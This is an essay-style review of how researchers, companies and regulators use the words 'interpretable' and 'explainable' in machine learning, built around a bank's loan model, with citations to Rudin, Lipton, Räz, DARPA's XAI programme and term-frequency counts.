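Rudin proposes calling approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of "explanations". The bank could then say that its network tends to refuse people from certain postcodes, which would be true even though the network never uses postcodes.

Páez also objects to calling approximations explanations, but he starts from the premise that explanations must be true. He and Rudin largely agree about what the word "explanation" suggests to people. They rank the terms differently because he asks what a model would need to deserve the name "explainable", while she looks at what researchers supply under that name. Both points can be true, because "explainable" may be the stronger claim even if work described that way usually provides less than work described as "interpretable".

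In their later paper, Rudin and colleagues write that "Interpretable ML is not a subset of XAI" and complain that surveys group the two together. They date the term XAI to about 2016 and trace the work behind it to attempts to approximate one function with a simpler one, which usually loses accuracy. Someone who trains an interpretable model can look for any simple model that fits the data well, without having to copy a black box. Rudin and colleagues also worry that explanations give black boxes authority, and that a bank with a plausible explanation of its network will stop looking for a model that doesn't need explaining.

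Their usage has some historical support. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that the statistician Leo Breiman was already using "interpretability" in 2001 for models that people can follow, and that his method for building decision trees dates from 1984. But other researchers use the word more broadly. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in a history also called *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the field back more than 200 years to regression and include in it recent methods that work on any model, even black boxes. An auditor who reads "interpretable" in a bank's documents therefore can't assume that the bank means it in Rudin's sense.

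### The ranking in later surveys

Several surveys have adopted something close to Rudin's ranking. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for explaining networks that process linked data, such as molecules or social networks. Yuan and colleagues call a model interpretable if the model itself provides interpretations of its predictions that people can understand, and give a decision tree as an example. They call a model explainable if it is still a black box but people "could potentially" understand its predictions through post hoc methods. By this definition, the bank could call its network explainable before anyone had explained any of its decisions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that usage is not standardised and hope that others will adopt their distinction.

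Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, define interpretability as a person's ability to follow a model's decision process without external aids. They define explainability as the ability to give people insights into a model's decisions, even if the exact logic is too complex to trace and the explanations don't capture everything the model does. Like Rudin, they therefore use "interpretable" for the stronger claim, but they treat building simpler models and explaining complicated ones as two approaches within one field, XAI.

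Mumuni and Mumuni distinguish the two words but then say they will use them loosely and interchangeably, as is common in the literature. They define an interpretable model as one that either has an obvious prediction mechanism or highlights "some link" between inputs and outputs. The second condition is so weak that a black box with a list of SHAP scores might meet it. Leblanc, who keeps the words distinct, observes that authors often write "interpretability" where he would write "explainability", but not the reverse. If he is right, "interpretable" is the less reliable label in practice, even though it claims more in Rudin's sense.

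### How people follow linear models and trees

If "interpretable" is a strong claim because people can follow the model, it matters what following a model involves. In the philosophical paper *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines this for models that almost everyone considers interpretable. He sets aside whether the model is right about the world and asks how people grasp the function that turns its inputs into outputs. By grasping he means something people can teach and check, such as predicting how the output changes when an input changes, rather than just a feeling of having understood.

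A linear model has the form

$$f(X) = \beta + w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \dots + w_nX_n$$

where each input $X_i$ has a weight $w_i$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Suppose the bank estimates risk as $0.05 + 0.2d + 0.1m$, where $d$ is debts as a share of income and $m$ is 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise. If an applicant's debts rise from 30% to 40% of her income, her risk goes up by two percentage points. The same is true for someone whose debts rise from 70% to 80%, and for someone who has missed a payment. Räz says that this is why people can follow linear models: each input contributes separately, and whoever knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere.

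In a decision tree, by contrast, the effect of changing one feature can depend on its starting value and on the other features. The example tree refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and anyone else whose debts exceed half their income. For applicants who haven't missed a payment, a rise in debts from 30% to 40% of income changes nothing, while a rise from 45% to 55% turns a loan into a refusal. For applicants who have missed one, no change in debts affects the decision. People can't infer the outcome for one group from the outcome for another. They follow the tree from the top, seeing how the questions divide applicants into groups and then looking up the answer for each group.

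Räz looks for a mathematical property that would explain why both kinds of model are interpretable, and doesn't find one. Small trees needn't be linear, smooth or continuous, and their outputs needn't move in one direction as an input rises. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, such as a model that gives every applicant a 15% risk. Räz calls these maximally interpretable, though a bank couldn't use one to compare applicants.

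More flexible models keep some of these advantages. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that risk can fall with age and then level off, but it still adds up the contributions of the inputs. A loan officer can look at the curves one at a time. Another type, MARS, allows inputs to interact but builds everything from simple straight-line pieces. Räz uses these cases to identify four things that make a model harder to follow: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These trade off against each other, so he doubts that anyone can give each model a single interpretability score.

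Räz gives Rudin a partial answer to critics who say that interpretability has no clear meaning, because he can say precisely what people grasp about each kind of model. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but people can still check each proof. But he finds no principled point at which a decision tree becomes too large to be interpretable, so two banks could honestly apply the label to models that differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

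### When people can't follow the model, or misread it

The most obvious problem is size. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton points out that people can lose their overall grasp of a linear model with many inputs even if they understand linear models in general. Räz replies that this is true of every kind of model, and that interpretability comes in degrees. He adds that a small decision tree can be easy to follow even if the data contain hundreds of inputs, because people can ignore the inputs it doesn't use.

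Rudin answers that a large model's decisions can still have short reasons. A bank might refuse a loan if an applicant has at least four bad past trades (credit accounts that went wrong), or a short credit history and one bad trade, or any of several hundred other combinations. The full list might take pages, but the bank only needs to show a refused applicant one combination that applies to her. That reason is true and is enough by itself to produce the refusal. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to check the whole model, or to an applicant who fixes that problem and finds that another combination also applies.

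The smallest model is also not always the easiest to accept. Rudin and colleagues cite earlier researchers who observed that people resist overly simple representations of complex relations. For loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest feeding the results of several small models into a larger one, with each small model covering one factor, such as length of credit history or past defaults.

Lipton also objects that linear models often need specially constructed inputs to predict as well as more complex models. For example, a bank might replace an applicant's monthly balances with a single measure of how unusual her recent spending has been. The model would be short, but she would not know how to change that number. Räz agrees that such inputs may make a model less interpretable, but he treats this as a problem about the relation between the model and the world, which he has set aside. A refused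 applicant can't easily set it aside, because she knows her balances and spending but not the constructed measure, and she would have to understand how it was constructed to follow the decision from the facts she knows.

People can also follow a model correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line. In one the points scatter around the line, in another they form a curve, and in a third a single outlier tilts the line. Someone who has only the line can compute every prediction but can't tell which pattern the data follow. A loan officer who reads a bank's linear model without seeing the data has the same difficulty.

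Leblanc also argues that being able to follow a model doesn't establish that it is fair, robust or reliable, and that two people may disagree about whether they can follow it. Rudin and colleagues would accept much of this. One of their principles is that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust, and may lead people to distrust them. The models give people information for deciding whether to trust them, and experiments are needed to find out how well people use it.

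Leblanc proposes using explanation methods on interpretable models as well. He thinks the two approaches complement each other, because a model doesn't show everything worth knowing about it, such as which past borrowers most influenced its rules. Rudin and colleagues say that SHAP and LIME are unnecessary for interpretable models, which already show which inputs they use and how. This is clearly right for a three-rule list. But if a model had thirty inputs, a loan officer might well want a summary, and an engineer could check the summary against the model. Leblanc cites a fast version of SHAP that can give a nonzero score to an input with no influence on the prediction. If the model were a short tree, anyone could spot that error by checking whether the input appears in it.

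### Whether a suitable simple model exists

This assumes the bank can find an interpretable model that predicts well enough. Zhou and colleagues say that such models are not always feasible, because some problems need a minimum of complexity, and that post hoc explanations are then the best path to understanding. Alcarva's data from an online lender could be an example of such a problem, since the neural network predicted better than the logistic regression.

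Rudin replies that a good simple model usually exists when outcomes are noisy. Two loan applicants with identical files may turn out differently because one later falls ill, so no model can predict default perfectly. Many different models will then have nearly the best achievable accuracy, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. A large set of good models probably contains groups of similar models. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a group that contains a complicated model is likely to include a simpler one that predicts nearly as well.

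She contrasts this with recognising objects in photographs, where the right answer isn't random because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. In her 2025 paper she grants that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and limits her argument to noisy problems. She still thinks people can build some interpretability into image models. In one design, a network identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with typical examples from the training pictures, and those comparisons are part of the calculation.

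Some of Rudin's best evidence comes from credit scoring. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, told Breiman that his interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman considered this an exception. In 2018 the company, by then called FICO, ran a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to her, interpretable models did just as well on the data, and one of them, an additive model from her own group, won a prize.

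Rudin considers logistic regression too simple to be a fair test, so Alcarva's result doesn't refute her. She would want the bank to try additive models and carefully optimised trees. Rudin and colleagues show how much the training method can matter. On a standard test dataset, Breiman's 1984 method produced a tree with 16 endpoints and 69% accuracy on new cases, while a modern method found one with 9 endpoints and 73% accuracy. But nobody knows whether such models would close the gap until someone fits them to the bank's data.

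Her claim is also difficult to test. Rudin and colleagues say there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concede that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity (using few inputs or rules). Since they let each field define interpretability for itself, a bank whose small decision tree predicts badly could try a larger model and call that interpretable too. The claim would be easier to test if the bank had to decide in advance how much complexity its loan officers could handle.

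The existence of many good models is also a problem for explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is less critical of post hoc methods than Rudin. It accepts that they can succeed in principle, though ordinary training doesn't guarantee it, but adds that even faithful explanations can be arbitrary because of the Rashomon problem. For example, an applicant might learn the true reason a bank's network rejected her, even though an equally accurate network would have approved her loan.

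The same thing could happen with two equally accurate trees, so choosing an interpretable model doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Rudin regards having several such trees as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. The refused applicant may disagree, but if the bank published its tree, she could at least see which rule counted against her and argue that the bank should have chosen a different tree.

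Rudin has suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Under the weaker rule, a bank would have to try building an interpretable model before claiming that it needed the network.

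## The view that neither word has a fixed meaning

Some researchers think nobody can settle which word claims more, because people use each word for several different things. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, noticed that many papers called their models interpretable but few said what they meant by it. He concluded from the literature that they shared no unwritten definition, so the term was ill-defined and claims made with it had a "quasi-scientific character". If he is right, a bank that calls its loan model interpretable has told a refused applicant nothing she can check. Others have made the same complaint about "explainable".

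### What "interpretability" covers

Lipton starts with why people want interpretable models, and one common reason is trust. If trust only means confidence that the model predicts well, good test results should be enough, and interpretability serves no purpose. But a bank may also care which loan applications the model gets wrong. If the model errs only where loan officers would err too, the bank loses little by letting it make the decisions. A model with the same error rate that gets easy applications wrong still needs someone to watch it.

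Others want to know whether a model will keep working once people act on it. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it might treat those patients less aggressively, and the prediction would no longer hold. People also hope interpretability will give them clues about causes, help them make decisions, or provide evidence of discrimination.

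These aims can conflict. An applicant refused credit wants to know which inputs count so that she can improve her next application. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before, which raises their score without necessarily making them more likely to repay. Showing applicants which inputs count may therefore help them but make the credit model's predictions less accurate.

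The properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable vary just as much. Lipton divides them into post hoc explanations and transparency, by which he means some understanding of how the model works. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
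- It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example because they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The made-up network that used only debts and missed payments is simulatable, since anyone can work out its answer with a pencil. A linear model with 300 inputs isn't, but each of its weights may have a plain meaning, and its training is much better understood than the network's. Which model is more interpretable depends on which property one means, so Lipton rejects the popular claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than neural networks.

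Even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. Lipton mentions a model of flu risk in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. Suppose 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people are vaccinated. Among older people, 10% of the vaccinated and 15% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among younger people, 2% and 3% do. The vaccine helps both groups, but overall 8.4% of vaccinated people and 5.4% of unvaccinated people catch flu, because most vaccinated people are older. Adding age to a linear model changes the weight on vaccination from +3 percentage points to −3.

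Lipton also counts post hoc explanation as a form of interpretability. He thinks it is the only form that applies to people, since nobody can follow the workings of a loan officer's brain, but the officer can give reasons afterwards. Rudin uses "interpretable" in a sense that excludes post hoc explanation. Adding SHAP scores to a network could therefore make it interpretable in one of Lipton's senses but not in Rudin's.

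He supports post hoc explanations with reservations. He warns that developers who try to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He notes that universities have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality when the real basis was often racial or gender discrimination.

### Definitions that conflict

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) adapted a dictionary definition to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This makes explaining part of what "interpretable" means, so the definition doesn't settle which word makes the stronger claim. They also leave open what counts as an explanation, adding that a formal definition "remains elusive".

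Doshi-Velez and Kim expected a dictionary definition of "interpretable" to settle little, and they objected mainly to the evidence researchers gave for calling a model interpretable. Some researchers showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must somehow be interpretable. Others declared a class of models, such as rule lists, interpretable and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted to use experiments to determine what the word meant.

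Many later writers offered more definitions instead. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, list 17 common terms, including "intelligibility" and "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably without defining. They also quote circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys of the field, and found no agreement on what either word means. They then proposed their own distinction, in which explainability provides insights to a particular audience to meet a need, and interpretability is how far those insights make sense given what that audience knows.

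The same definition has even been used for both words. According to Sokol and Flach, Biran and Cotton defined *explainability* as "the degree to which an observer can understand the ...". Miller, who treats the two words as equivalent, credits Biran and Cotton with the same definition of *interpretability*. Miller's work is one of 13 whose definitions Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collected in an online supplement to *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. Molnar, also in the supplement, defines interpretability in almost the same way but calls explainability "a stronger term".

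Two other reviews contradict each other. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, says interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?". Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, say the reverse.

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Stronger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, in Zschech and colleagues | How well an observer can understand the cause of a decision | The same | Neither |
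| Molnar, in Zschech and colleagues | How well a person can understand the cause of a decision | Interpretability plus additional context | Explainability |
| Zhou and colleagues | A person can follow the decision process without aids | People get insights into decisions, even if the exact logic is too complex to trace | Interpretability |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | How the model works internally | Why the model made a particular decision | Interpretability |
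| Rogha | Why: how the output relates to the inputs | How: the internal procedures behind the output | Explainability |

Only Miller and Molnar compare the words outright. For the other three, the last column shows which word requires more knowledge of the model's internal workings.

The difference could matter in practice, for example if a contract requires a bank to use an "interpretable" model. An auditor who had learned the word from Ramachandram and colleagues would ask to see how the model works inside. An auditor who had learned it from Rogha might accept an account of how the output changes with income and debt, which the bank could produce without examining the model's inner workings.

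Mumuni and Mumuni, who knowingly use the words interchangeably, are less worried. They accept that there is no consensus on exact definitions, but say that "a fuzzy notion of what they mean is not a subject in dispute". They are right insofar as all five definitions in the table are about people learning something about a model. But Rogha disagrees with Ramachandram and colleagues about more than exact wording, because they differ on which word refers to the inside of the model.

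### Why the recipient matters

Sokol and Flach define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding". By this definition, whether a model is explainable depends on the person as well as the model, because the person has to reason about information that reveals how the model works and needs some background knowledge to do so.

They illustrate this with decision trees. A short tree is transparent, and it is also explainable to someone who knows how to read a tree and what the inputs mean. If the tree grows to several hundred questions, every rule is still visible, but few people can reason their way through it. An algorithm could do that reasoning for them by finding a neighbouring endpoint of the tree where the decision is different and reporting the condition that separates the two. This would give a refused applicant a counterfactual explanation that she could understand without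 taking in the whole tree.

Short trees can also mislead readers who lack the background knowledge. Sokol and Flach cite Bell and colleagues, who reported that diagrams of trees led people without technical training to think that the question at the top was about the most important feature. The first question in the bank's example tree is about missed payments, so applicants might conclude that missed payments matter most, even if the bank refuses far more people because of their debts.

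On this account, calling a model "explainable" is incomplete without saying to whom. Sokol and Flach suggest testing people with questions to find out whether they have understood. An applicant who can repeat the bank's reason but can't say what would happen if she applied again with a smaller debt has only memorised the reason.

### Replacing the label with a specific claim

Lipton proposes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which definition they are using. If they mean that the model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they offer post hoc explanations, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it.

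Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the evidence should match the claim, and they describe three kinds of test. The most direct has people do the real task. The bank could give loan officers real applications with and without explanations, and count how many of the model's errors they catch. A cheaper kind uses simpler tasks and people without special training, who might read an explanation and then predict the model's output, or say what change to the input would reverse it. The cheapest uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this last kind is most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the type of model.

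Putting these proposals together, a bank would state what it is explaining, to whom, how faithful the account is and how it tested this. Ramachandram and colleagues propose a longer template with twelve elements, including the results of user studies and the situations in which explanations may mislead. With made-up results, "our loan model is explainable" might become:

> When we refuse an applicant, we give her the three facts in her file that raised her estimated risk most, according to SHAP. The list covers our network's estimate for her alone. It does not describe the whole network or show why people default. To test the lists, we took 2,000 refused applications, replaced the three listed facts with values typical of successful applicants, and ran the network again. It approved 82% of them, compared with 31% when we replaced three facts at random. We also showed 200 past applicants their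 lists and asked which of two changes would have lowered their risk more, and 62% answered correctly.

The list apparently picks out facts that affect the network's decisions, although in 18% of cases changing them did not reverse the refusal. The applicants did much worse, scoring 62% when guessing would have given 50%. That is the score one would expect if about a quarter of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. Someone who read only the word "explainable" would learn neither result.

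If the bank used the short tree, its statement could be much shorter: "We decide every application by asking these two questions." The bank wouldn't need to measure faithfulness, because the tree makes the decisions, but it should still check that applicants can use the tree correctly. The distinction Rudin cares about most, between a model people can follow and a separate account of a black box, would therefore remain clear without either label.

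The claim should name the method, because another method might produce a different list. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) …*, a viewpoint article in an AI research journal, cites recent findings that post hoc methods systematically disagree about the same cases. A bank could run several methods and publish the list it liked best. It could also choose a flattering test, or one that uses altered files unlike any real applicant's.

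Specific claims can therefore mislead people too, but an auditor who knows the method and the test can repeat the test and try others. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) takes up the concerns of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim but puts less weight on definitions. It warns that unverified intuitions can lead researchers to misunderstand their models.

### Whether a fixed convention would help

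One reply is that people should agree on what the words mean, since even an arbitrary convention can be useful. Saeed and Omlin report calls for agreed definitions so that researchers can share results more easily, and ask how anyone can tell, without a satisfactory definition of interpretability, whether a new method explains models better. The bank's replacement statement is also about a hundred words long, which is too long for a heading or a search box.

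Some evidence suggests that a rough convention already exists. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. Seven said the words were interchangeable. But ten associated explainability with accounts of a model's outputs, and ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable and still associated explainability with outputs. Most of the interviewees wanted common definitions. The sample is small, and most of the 94 experts the researchers contacted didn't take part.

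Ramachandram and colleagues make about the same distinction. So does *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a paper about judging the credibility of web domains. It connects interpretability with a model's internal mechanics and explainability with reasons given afterwards.

Not everyone follows this convention. Packt's *Understanding the difference between interpretability and explainability*, a textbook section, advises readers not to use the words interchangeably, but acknowledges that most practitioners make no distinction and that "many academics reverse the definitions provided in this book". Dhaini and colleagues found that terminology varied more among researchers than among practitioners, so the people best placed to set a convention seem to agree least. Official bodies also differ. The NIST report uses "explanation"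 for the mechanism behind an output, while the Royal Society, as quoted in XAI Tutorials' *Terminology*, uses "interpretability" for understanding how the technology works.

Researchers who propose a distinction often begin by noting the lack of agreement, and their proposals then add to the disagreement. Saeed and Omlin did this in 2021, and so did Sokol and Flach. Agreement may still be possible. For instance, a regulator could define the words for the purposes of one law, and banks would have to follow those definitions.

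Even then, the convention would leave out much of what an applicant needs to know. The 2026 paper on web domains defines both words clearly and argues on that basis that its system offers insight through the justifications it produces, but it also states that the researchers did not evaluate the quality of those justifications. A reader who knows the convention learns what kind of account the system gives, but not whether that account is good. A fixed convention would help researchers find and compare each other's work, but the bank would still have to say how faithful its explanations are and how it knows.

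### Where the three views part

People who hold the three views can agree on much about the loan model itself. Páez, Rudin and Lipton all accept that a post hoc account can mislead. The remaining dispute is partly about readers, and more definitions won't resolve it.

If either of the first two views is right, applicants will expect more from one word than from the other, though the views differ on which. If neither word has a fixed meaning, applicants should differ widely in what they expect, or expect nothing definite.

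Another question is whether the inference changes trust. An applicant could take "explainable" to mean that the bank will give her the real reasons for its decision, but trust the bank no more, because she discounts whatever banks write on their websites. Researchers can test for a wording effect by describing the same model to two groups of people, changing only the word, and checking whether their judgements differ.

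The last question is whether something other than the wording causes over-trust. A loan officer might rely too much on the network because its SHAP chart looks precise, or because she has no time to question it. Renaming the chart a "summary of predictions", as Rudin suggests, would then make little difference, and the bank would do better to show her cases in which the chart was wrong.

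## How researchers, companies, the press and regulators use the words

In a passage from their early survey of XAI (2018), reproduced by Zschech and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada note that people in machine learning use "interpretable" more than "explainable", although "explainable" is part of the field's name. They add that some people in industry prefer a third term, "intelligible AI".

### Counts of the two words in research papers

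Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for exact phrases. For 2018 they found 22 works with "explainable artificial intelligence" and 33 with either "interpretable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". These numbers are tiny and come from a rough first search, but they fit what Adadi and Berrada wrote that year. By 2024 the order had reversed:

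| Exact phrase | Works in Web of Science for 2024 |
|---|---|
| "explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 |
| "interpretable machine learning" | 960 |
| "interpretable artificial intelligence" | 64 |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that researchers prefer "explainable" by about 31 to 1. With the middle row included, the ratio is much smaller:

$$\frac{1963}{960 + 64} \approx 1.9$$

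The figure is slightly higher if some works contain both "interpretable" phrases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka got similar results when they added "explainable machine learning" to their search for "explainable artificial intelligence". Few works therefore seem to use "explainable machine learning" without also using "explainable artificial intelligence". Researchers apparently choose the adjective partly to suit the noun, writing "explainable" before "AI" and "interpretable" before "machine learning".

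Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also charted results from Scopus, a similar database, and concluded that publications on explainable AI dominate. But for that chart they searched for "interpretable" only in front of "artificial intelligence", which leaves out the phrase that researchers use far more often. An older chart of Scopus results up to December 2019, which Leblanc reproduces, omits the same phrase.

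Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched Scopus more broadly in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*. For 2025, they found 8,097 works with both "machine learning" and "interpretable" anywhere in the title, abstract or keywords, and 7,767 with "interpretability" instead of "interpretable". They write both that "explainable" overtook "interpretable" in 2022 and that the search for "interpretable" grew fastest. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the text gives no number for "explainable", so I would not put much weight on the ranking.

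A broad search also picks up papers about other subjects. A medical paper that calls its risk score "interpretable" in the last line of the abstract counts as much as a paper about how to make risk scores interpretable. This is probably one reason the Scopus count for 2025 is more than eight times the Web of Science count for "interpretable machine learning" in 2024.

Leblanc made his own count of computer-science preprints. His interpretability search looked for "interpretability" or "interpretable" in the title, or for either word followed by "machine learning" in the abstract. His explainability search used the equivalent terms but also accepted "XAI" alone in the title or abstract. "Interpretable" has no common abbreviation, so the explainability search was broader. He thinks the resulting trend may mean that researchers are neglecting interpretable models and instead training black boxes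 and then explaining them.

His counts are weak evidence for this, because he also warns that "interpretability" often refers to what he calls explainability. If researchers switched from calling their post hoc methods "interpretability" to calling them "explainability", the counts would change even if the research did not.

The titles of famous papers show how little the choice between "explain" and "interpret" reveals about a method. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers on XAI. Of all computer-science papers, the two that computer scientists in this collection cited most introduced LIME and SHAP. Both methods are post hoc, but the LIME paper's title contains "Explaining" and the SHAP paper's title contains "Interpreting".

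Jacovi therefore searched for both families of words, along with terms such as "saliency" and "feature importance". Researchers who want to keep the two words apart also have to search for both. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) use XAI to mean post hoc methods and reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow by design. This is the usage of Rudin, a co-author. But to find XAI papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, they had to search the abstracts for "interpretable" and "interpretability" too, because many people use those words for post hoc work.

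Adadi and Berrada were therefore probably right about their own time, and since then "explainable AI" has become very common in academic writing. The counts can't show whether companies and newspapers also prefer it, because the databases contain academic work.

### How DARPA spread "explainable AI"

The abbreviation XAI is older than most of the research it now describes. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces it to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. It also cites Adadi and Berrada's view that the term became popular because of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme in 2015, launched it in May 2017 and ended it in 2021.

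DARPA's managers said they chose "explainable" for the programme's name over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because they wanted to make AI systems easier for people to understand through effective explanations. They therefore cared about what an explanation did for the person who received it, and wanted psychologists as well as computer scientists to work on the programme.

David Gunning presented the plan to possible bidders in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. His slides describe the intended user as someone who depends on a system's decisions, such as an analyst picking out important items from a huge collection of video or an operator sending autonomous vehicles on missions. In the slides, this user asks "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" when working with existing systems, but can say "I understand why" and "I know when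 to trust you" when working with an explainable one.

Showing people when to trust a model is a lot to ask of an explanation. To know when to trust the bank's network, a loan officer would need to know where it does badly, for example on self-employed applicants. She couldn't learn that from a chart of SHAP scores for one applicant.

Gunning listed three ways to build such systems:

- modify deep learning so that the networks learn features people can explain;
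- train "interpretable models" that have more structure;
- infer an explainable model from any black box, which is how one makes a surrogate.

For DARPA, "interpretable" therefore described one route to explainable AI. Rudin and colleagues later rejected this arrangement, writing that interpretable machine learning is not a subset of XAI. Others used the words much as DARPA did. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguished several notions of explainable AI and used "interpretable" for one of them, systems whose workings a user can analyse mathematically.

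The programme also had enough money to spread its name, since researchers tend to use a programme's name in the papers it funds. Gunning expected to fund about 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, or about $6 million to $24 million a year in total.

The timing also fits DARPA's influence. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found two works with "explainable artificial intelligence" for 2017, 22 for 2018, and rapid growth after that. But works with the "interpretable" phrases also started to increase quickly after 2018, so DARPA can't be the only reason interest in the subject grew. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy* also mentions the debate about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. DARPA may have had more influence on which word people chose than on how much research they did.

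### What business writers and practitioners promise

The Enterprisers Project's *What is explainable AI?*, a guide for business readers, quotes a definition by Keith Collins, an executive at the analytics company SAS. He treats "explainable AI" and "interpretable AI" as one term, meaning that people can easily understand how the technology reached a decision, with the help of automatically generated graphs or text. The guide also compares explainable AI to "showing your work" in a maths problem and describes it as a transparent service that people can take apart and understand.

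A bank that uses a short decision tree could show the steps that led to each decision. A surrogate is a second model built from the first model's outputs, and it provides steps that would lead to those outputs but may not be the ones the first model followed.

Software often presents post hoc explanations as graphs and short texts of the kind that Collins mentions. But the understanding he says people will get from them is closer to what Rudin's interpretable models offer. A bank manager who read his definition might buy a tool that draws SHAP charts and believe that her staff could now follow the network's path to each decision.

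One executive's definition can't show how companies in general use the words, and other writing for practitioners uses them differently. The MyJoyOnline article on banking uses "explainable AI" as a name for a set of tools. Packt's textbook defines the two words the opposite way from many academics, so someone who learned them there could easily swap their meanings when reading an academic survey.

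In interviews, Dhaini and colleagues asked practitioners why they explained their models. A data scientist at a small AI consultancy said that explanations serve to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". Some of those clients, such as doctors, were afraid to trust a black box.

Thirteen of the 15 interviewees gave at least one motive that Dhaini and colleagues class as justifying a model's results, such as building trust or complying with the law. Eleven said the explanation methods they used were not good enough for their goals, so at least nine people were in both groups. The sample is small and includes academics, but it suggests that people often use explanations to justify models while doubting the explanations.

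Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had explained a model. Twenty said increasing trust was one of their goals, and only three mentioned complying with regulations.

DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately, which is different from "enhancing trust." If an explanation shows a loan officer that the network misjudges self-employed applicants, she should trust it less for those applicants. DARPA could have counted this drop in trust as a success, but a company that wants to sell the network has less reason to welcome it.

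### Claims that researchers haven't tested

Researchers, like companies, sometimes claim more than they have tested. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search of Scopus for papers on XAI and a closer look at those with terms that suggested experiments with people, such as "end users" or "trials". Of these, 237 were on topic and had wording consistent with claims that people could understand the explanations. Nearly half of the papers that made this claim directly had not tested it on people. Only 0.7% of all the XAI papers in the search provided evidence from a human evaluation.

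The figure of 0.7% is probably too low, because the search would miss papers that described their user tests in unusual words. Moshkovitz and colleagues instead had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from the three conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11% of the papers included a user study.

This figure is also rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and disagreed with three, an error rate about as large as the share of papers with user studies. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Still, both counts would have to be very wrong for most XAI papers to have tested their explanations on people.

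A paper without a user study doesn't necessarily exaggerate. A faster way to compute SHAP scores doesn't need to be tested on loan applicants unless the paper also claims that it helps applicants understand. The 0.7% is therefore less worrying than the finding that nearly half of the papers with a direct claim had not tested it.

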